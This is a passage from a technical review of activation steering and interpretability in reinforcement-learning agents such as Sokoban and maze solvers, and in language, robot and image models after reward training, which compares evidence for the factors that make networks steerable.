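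In a small agent, features may not need to share channels. The Sokoban agent has 96 channels for 16 features: four directions of movement for boxes and four for the player, each over a short and a long time range. It uses three to six channels for each direction of box movement. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that these duplicate channels speed up planning, since each convolution can extend a plan by only one square and duplicates in several layers let the plan grow faster.

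Sparse autoencoders should reveal any further features hidden by superposition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on the Sokoban agent's 32 hidden-state channels at each square, and every feature they could interpret already existed in a single channel. Autoencoders for the multi-target maze agent likewise found no separate features for each object. However, 29 of the Sokoban agent's channels combine several directions of movement, so some features do share channels.

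Width also affects the random-vector control, because a random vector overlaps more with the intended direction in 32 dimensions than in 4,096. This may partly explain why random vectors did so well in the two-route Sokoban levels. No one seems to have compared how well edits work on one agent trained at several widths, so it remains a guess that small agents are easier to steer because they have less superposition.

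### What held in other Sokoban networks

The main Sokoban agent, DRC(3,3), is named for its three layers, which run three times before every move. Both research teams also trained agents with other architectures on the game, using only reward. A ResNet is a convolutional network without memory, made of blocks with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output.

| Network | Study | Plan decodable? | Edits |
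|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | Yes | Very successful for the agent's route, less so for the box's |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | Yes, in layers 6 to 9 | Successful in some layers, with vectors scaled up by 4 |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | Yes | Very successful at the first block, with vectors scaled up by 4 |
| DRC(1,1) | Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, F1 of 72.3 | Not reported |
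| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | Yes, F1 of 84.5 | Not reported |

The last two rows show that plans can be decoded from the DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, but not that the plans control the moves, because the appendix by Taufeeque and colleagues reports no edits to either network. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude more than this. Their 2024 study has three main findings about the DRC(3,3): it has a plan that controls its moves, the plan improves with extra computation, and the agent walks in circles to gain time for planning. They write that all three hold for the DRC(1,1) and that only the first holds for the ResNet. The edits by Bush and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, though in a different ResNet.

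The DRC(3,3), DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) all perform nine layer computations per move. They differ mainly in how those computations are arranged, although Bush and colleagues also trained the DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps and the other two for 100 million. Edits worked in all three, but the DRC(9,1) needed longer vectors than the others. A possible reason is that a repeated layer uses the same weights on each pass, so an added vector keeps its meaning from one pass to the next, whereas the DRC(9,1)'s nine separate layers can each encode information differently.

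Probe accuracy poorly predicted where edits would work. In the DRC(9,1), edits to the box's route worked much better at layer 6 than at layer 8, where the probes were somewhat more accurate. In the ResNet, the box probes improved until about the tenth block and the agent probes until about the sixteenth, yet edits at the first block were very successful. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block forms an initial plan and later blocks refine it, so changing the initial plan affects everything that follows.

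Residual connections could help such early edits persist. If δ is a small edit and J describes how a block's computation responds to it, an ordinary layer passes on Jδ, while a residual block passes on δ + Jδ, which still includes the original edit. This is only partly true in this ResNet, because each block sets negative values to zero after the addition, so an edit can't push an activation below zero.

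The success at the first of 24 blocks fits this explanation. However, the DRC(3,3) has no residual connections of this kind, and edits worked there with shorter vectors, so such connections aren't necessary. The ResNet also differs from the DRC in its depth and lack of memory, so isolating the effect of the residual connections would require removing them from an otherwise identical network.

The smaller ResNet spreads its plan over several layers. A probe on all its layers reached an F1 of 84.5, compared with 63.9 for the best single-layer probe. An edit to one layer might therefore change only part of the plan, much as single-layer edits did in Othello-GPT.

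### Memory can store an edit or overwrite it

A ResNet computes its plan from scratch at every step using the current board, so an edit affects later steps only through the moves it causes. A recurrent agent can carry an edit into later steps, though most edits to the DRC wore off.

The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues suggests why the DRC stores edits poorly. Recurrent layers of this type can keep information by copying the cell state from one step to the next, but when the researchers replaced the carried-over cell state with its average, the agent's success rate fell by only 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent solved no levels. The layers recompute the hidden state with convolutions at each step instead of copying it, so an edit lasts only if the convolutions keep regenerating it.

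New observations also erase parts of the plan. When the agent or a box moves to a new square, the encoder's signal at that square has the opposite sign to the planned move and erases it. This is useful in ordinary play because it removes moves the agent has already made.

Taufeeque and colleagues also changed how strongly the network regenerates its plan. On boards much larger than those in training, plans faded as they grew longer, and the agent failed on zigzag levels larger than 15×15. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic. The experiment changed only one property of a trained agent, but it measured the agent's own plans, so it is only a reasonable guess that added vectors would also last longer.

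### The diversity hypothesis

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with enemies and other hazards. They analyzed the agent's visual features well enough to edit the network and check which hazards then made it fail. They noticed that this success depended on the game generating its levels at random, and proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that reinforcement learning models become more interpretable as their training environments become more diverse.

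An agent trained on a few dozen levels can recognise each level by its background and memorise when to jump. It doesn't need a feature for traps, so its activations may have no direction for them. With 100,000 levels, memorising is harder than detecting traps, so the agent is more likely to learn a trap feature that works on every level.

Hilton and colleagues tested the hypothesis by varying the number of training levels and comparing how interpretable each agent's features were with how well the agent played unseen levels. Agents that generalised better tended to have more interpretable features. The experiment changes a single factor, which is rare in this field. However, its outcome is a human judgement about features, and a feature that people can name might still have little effect when edited.

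Later experiments test the link to steering only indirectly. The 15 maze networks differ only in how large a region the cheese could occupy during training. Turner found no clear benefit from a wider region when he subtracted the cheese vector, although his evidence came from few mazes. Diverse training environments also aren't enough to make steering work, since probe directions failed to redirect the agent trained on Craftax, which generates a new world for every episode.

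Results for Karvonen's chess models and Häon and colleagues' robot suggest that diversity of behaviour may matter as much as diversity of levels. Training on a single reward tends to remove alternative ways of acting, because the agent settles on whatever earns the most reward. Jeong and colleagues' theorem implies that steering can then change the agent's behaviour only a little.

### Does predicting the next token favour linear directions?

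There is a theoretical reason to expect linear directions in language models. It starts from the last layer's fixed link between activations and tokens, by which the log-odds of tokens A and B are h · (g_A − g_B). Suppose two contexts differ in only one concept, such as whether the text is in English or French, and their final activations are h and h′. Suppose also that changing the concept always shifts the log-odds by the same amount, k_AB, whatever the rest of the context. A model that predicts perfectly must then satisfy

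(h′ − h) · (g_A − g_B) = k_AB

for every pair of tokens. If the differences between token vectors span the whole activation space, only one vector solves all these equations. The concept therefore has the same direction in every context.

For example, suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the concept raises the log-odds of the first token relative to the third by 2 and lowers the log-odds of the second relative to the third by 1, then h′ − h must be (2, −1).

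Jiang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024 for a simplified model of text. They also argued that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favours linear directions even where the predictions alone don't require them. The equations above apply only to the last layer, and few concepts shift the odds by exactly the same amount in every context.

Much less of the argument applies to an agent trained on reward, partly because it has fewer outputs to compare. The last hidden layer of Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban agent has 256 units, but comparing the agent's four moves gives only three independent equations, which leaves 253 dimensions undetermined. A language model's vocabulary is usually large enough to constrain every dimension.

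Reward also doesn't fix the log-odds. If one of two moves is better, choosing it 99% or 99.99% of the time earns nearly the same reward, but the log-odds are 4.6 in one case and 9.2 in the other. Many algorithms add a bonus for random choices, which makes the ideal policy roughly

π(a|o) ∝ exp(Q(o, a) / τ)

Here Q is the expected future reward after action a, and τ sets the size of the bonus. The log-odds of two actions are proportional to the difference in their Q values. By this argument, a concept has a fixed direction only if it changes that difference by the same amount in every situation. "Going left is better" could meet this condition, whereas the effect of "there is cheese in the maze" varies because the cheese favours different moves from different squares.

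How closely a network's training resembles a language model's depends on its loss and output, not on whether it plays a game. Chess transformers trained on game records and robot policies that imitate movements as tokens use the same loss as language models. AlphaZero's policy head also learns to match probabilities, which come from its search. Even ordinary reinforcement learning is partly similar, because policy-gradient methods raise log π(a|o) for the agent's own actions, weighted by how much better than expected each one turned out, while imitation gives every demonstrated action a weight of 1. Gradient descent's bias toward linear directions might therefore partly carry over, but that would need its own proof.

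The Sokoban agents have linear directions for their plans even though they weren't trained by prediction, so a prediction loss isn't necessary for such directions to form. Researchers could measure its effect by training one network to predict an expert's moves and an identical one to maximize reward, then comparing the effects of the same edits in both.

### Do directions survive reinforcement learning?

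Language models allow a cleaner test of how reward training affects steering, because developers often apply reward training to an existing model. The architecture and the inputs used to compute a steering direction stay the same.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version of the model trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question. At each layer of both models, Nabi computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations on 200 reasoning problems and on 200 factual questions. The directions from the two models had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45 over the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.17 near the middle. Probe directions changed about as much. Yet a newly computed direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly in the trained model, so that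 model still represented the distinction, but along a different direction.

An old vector can still be useful at an average similarity of 0.45, since random directions in the model's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.03. If only the new direction matters for behaviour, the old vector should have the same effect at 2.2 times the strength. It would then also push the activations almost twice as far perpendicular to the new direction as along it, which could cause side effects.

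Nabi did not steer either model, so this is only a prediction. A classifier that used only word frequencies separated the two groups nearly as well, so the direction may encode vocabulary more than reasoning. Nabi also didn't train the second model, and other differences in its training may have contributed to the rotation. Sampling noise probably explains little of the rotation, since the difference of means and the probe direction within one model had an average similarity of 0.85.

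Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found much smaller changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on activations from before, during and after GRPO, so that each feature kept the same direction throughout. Most of the change was in about ten features, and it was larger in late layers. The features that grew stronger mainly represented formatting, such as breaks between steps. This method can't measure rotation directly, because a rotated direction would appear only as some features weakening and others strengthening.

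When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features' directions to the original model, it gave correct answers in the required format 19.2% of the time, up from 5.0%. The model trained by GRPO reached 17.5%, and random directions had no comparable effect. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly. Steering thus reproduced the main thing early reinforcement learning had taught the model, which was how to present answers. Training for 2,000 more steps did improve the model's reasoning, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

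Fixed vectors can also reproduce part of what reinforcement learning adds to a robot policy. Reinforcement learning shifted the activations of π0.5, a policy that had learned by imitation. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the original policy's success rates with those shifts added at four strengths.

| Tasks | Original policy | Shift added at α = 1 | Best strength | Share of the gain recovered at best |
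|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 82.8% | 84.4% | 88.2% (α = 0.5) | 50.0% |
| LIBERO Object | 95.4% | 97.6% | 98.8% (α = 2) | 89.5% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 85.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% (α = 1) | 60.3% |

The best results depend on choosing the steering strength, α, separately for each group of tasks. At α = 1, which adds the measured shift unscaled, the vectors recovered about 15%, 58% and 60% of the gains. On the Goal tasks, α = 2 lowered success to 73.2%, well below the original policy's rate.

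Vectors do even better in image generation. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with all its weights frozen. They achieved larger gains than ordinary reinforcement learning on both rewards tested, which were for rendering text correctly and matching human preferences. The paper also describes vectors fitted to imitate models that others had already fine-tuned. A small weight update of the same size recovered no more of the gain than the vectors did for models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, but detectably more for models fine-tuned by supervised training on example images. In this network, then, reinforcement learning acted more like adding vectors than supervised training did, although the two kinds of training also taught different things.

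Different vectors can steer the same model well. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained one vector per layer in language models and recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. It then trained new vectors at right angles to the earlier ones, and these also worked well on their own, with a modest loss. Low similarity between an old direction and a new one is therefore weak evidence that the old one has stopped working.

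These results count against the idea that reward training by itself makes a network hard to steer. But every network had learned a rich set of features from text, images or demonstrations before it received any reward. An agent trained on reward from the start, such as the maze-solving mouse, has no such features to reuse, and this may be the more important difference between it and a chatbot.

| Factor | Proposed effect | Best evidence | Strength of the evidence |
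|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial layout | An edit must specify a place | Single-square edits in Sokoban, and cheese vectors that fail elsewhere in the maze | Strong for convolutional agents, but no comparison with other layouts |
| Gates on each channel | Single channels carry concepts | Similar channels in five Sokoban agents | Moderate, without an ungated comparison |
| Superposition in narrow layers | Edits disturb other features | Autoencoders found nothing hidden in Sokoban | Weak, because no one varied width alone |
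| Residual connections | Early edits reach later layers | Successful edits at the first block of a ResNet | Weak, since edits also work without them |
| Recurrence | Memory stores or overwrites edits | Stronger recurrent weights let plans extend further | Moderate for plans, untested for steering vectors |
| Diverse environments | Features become general | CoinRun agents trained on different numbers of levels | Moderate for interpretability, weak for steering |
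| Prediction loss | Concepts become linear directions | A mathematical argument about the last layer | Weak for agents, some of which have linear directions without it |
| Reinforcement learning after other training | Directions rotate but vectors still work | A similarity of 0.45 before and after, and vectors that reproduce much of the gain | Moderate, without a direct test of old vectors |
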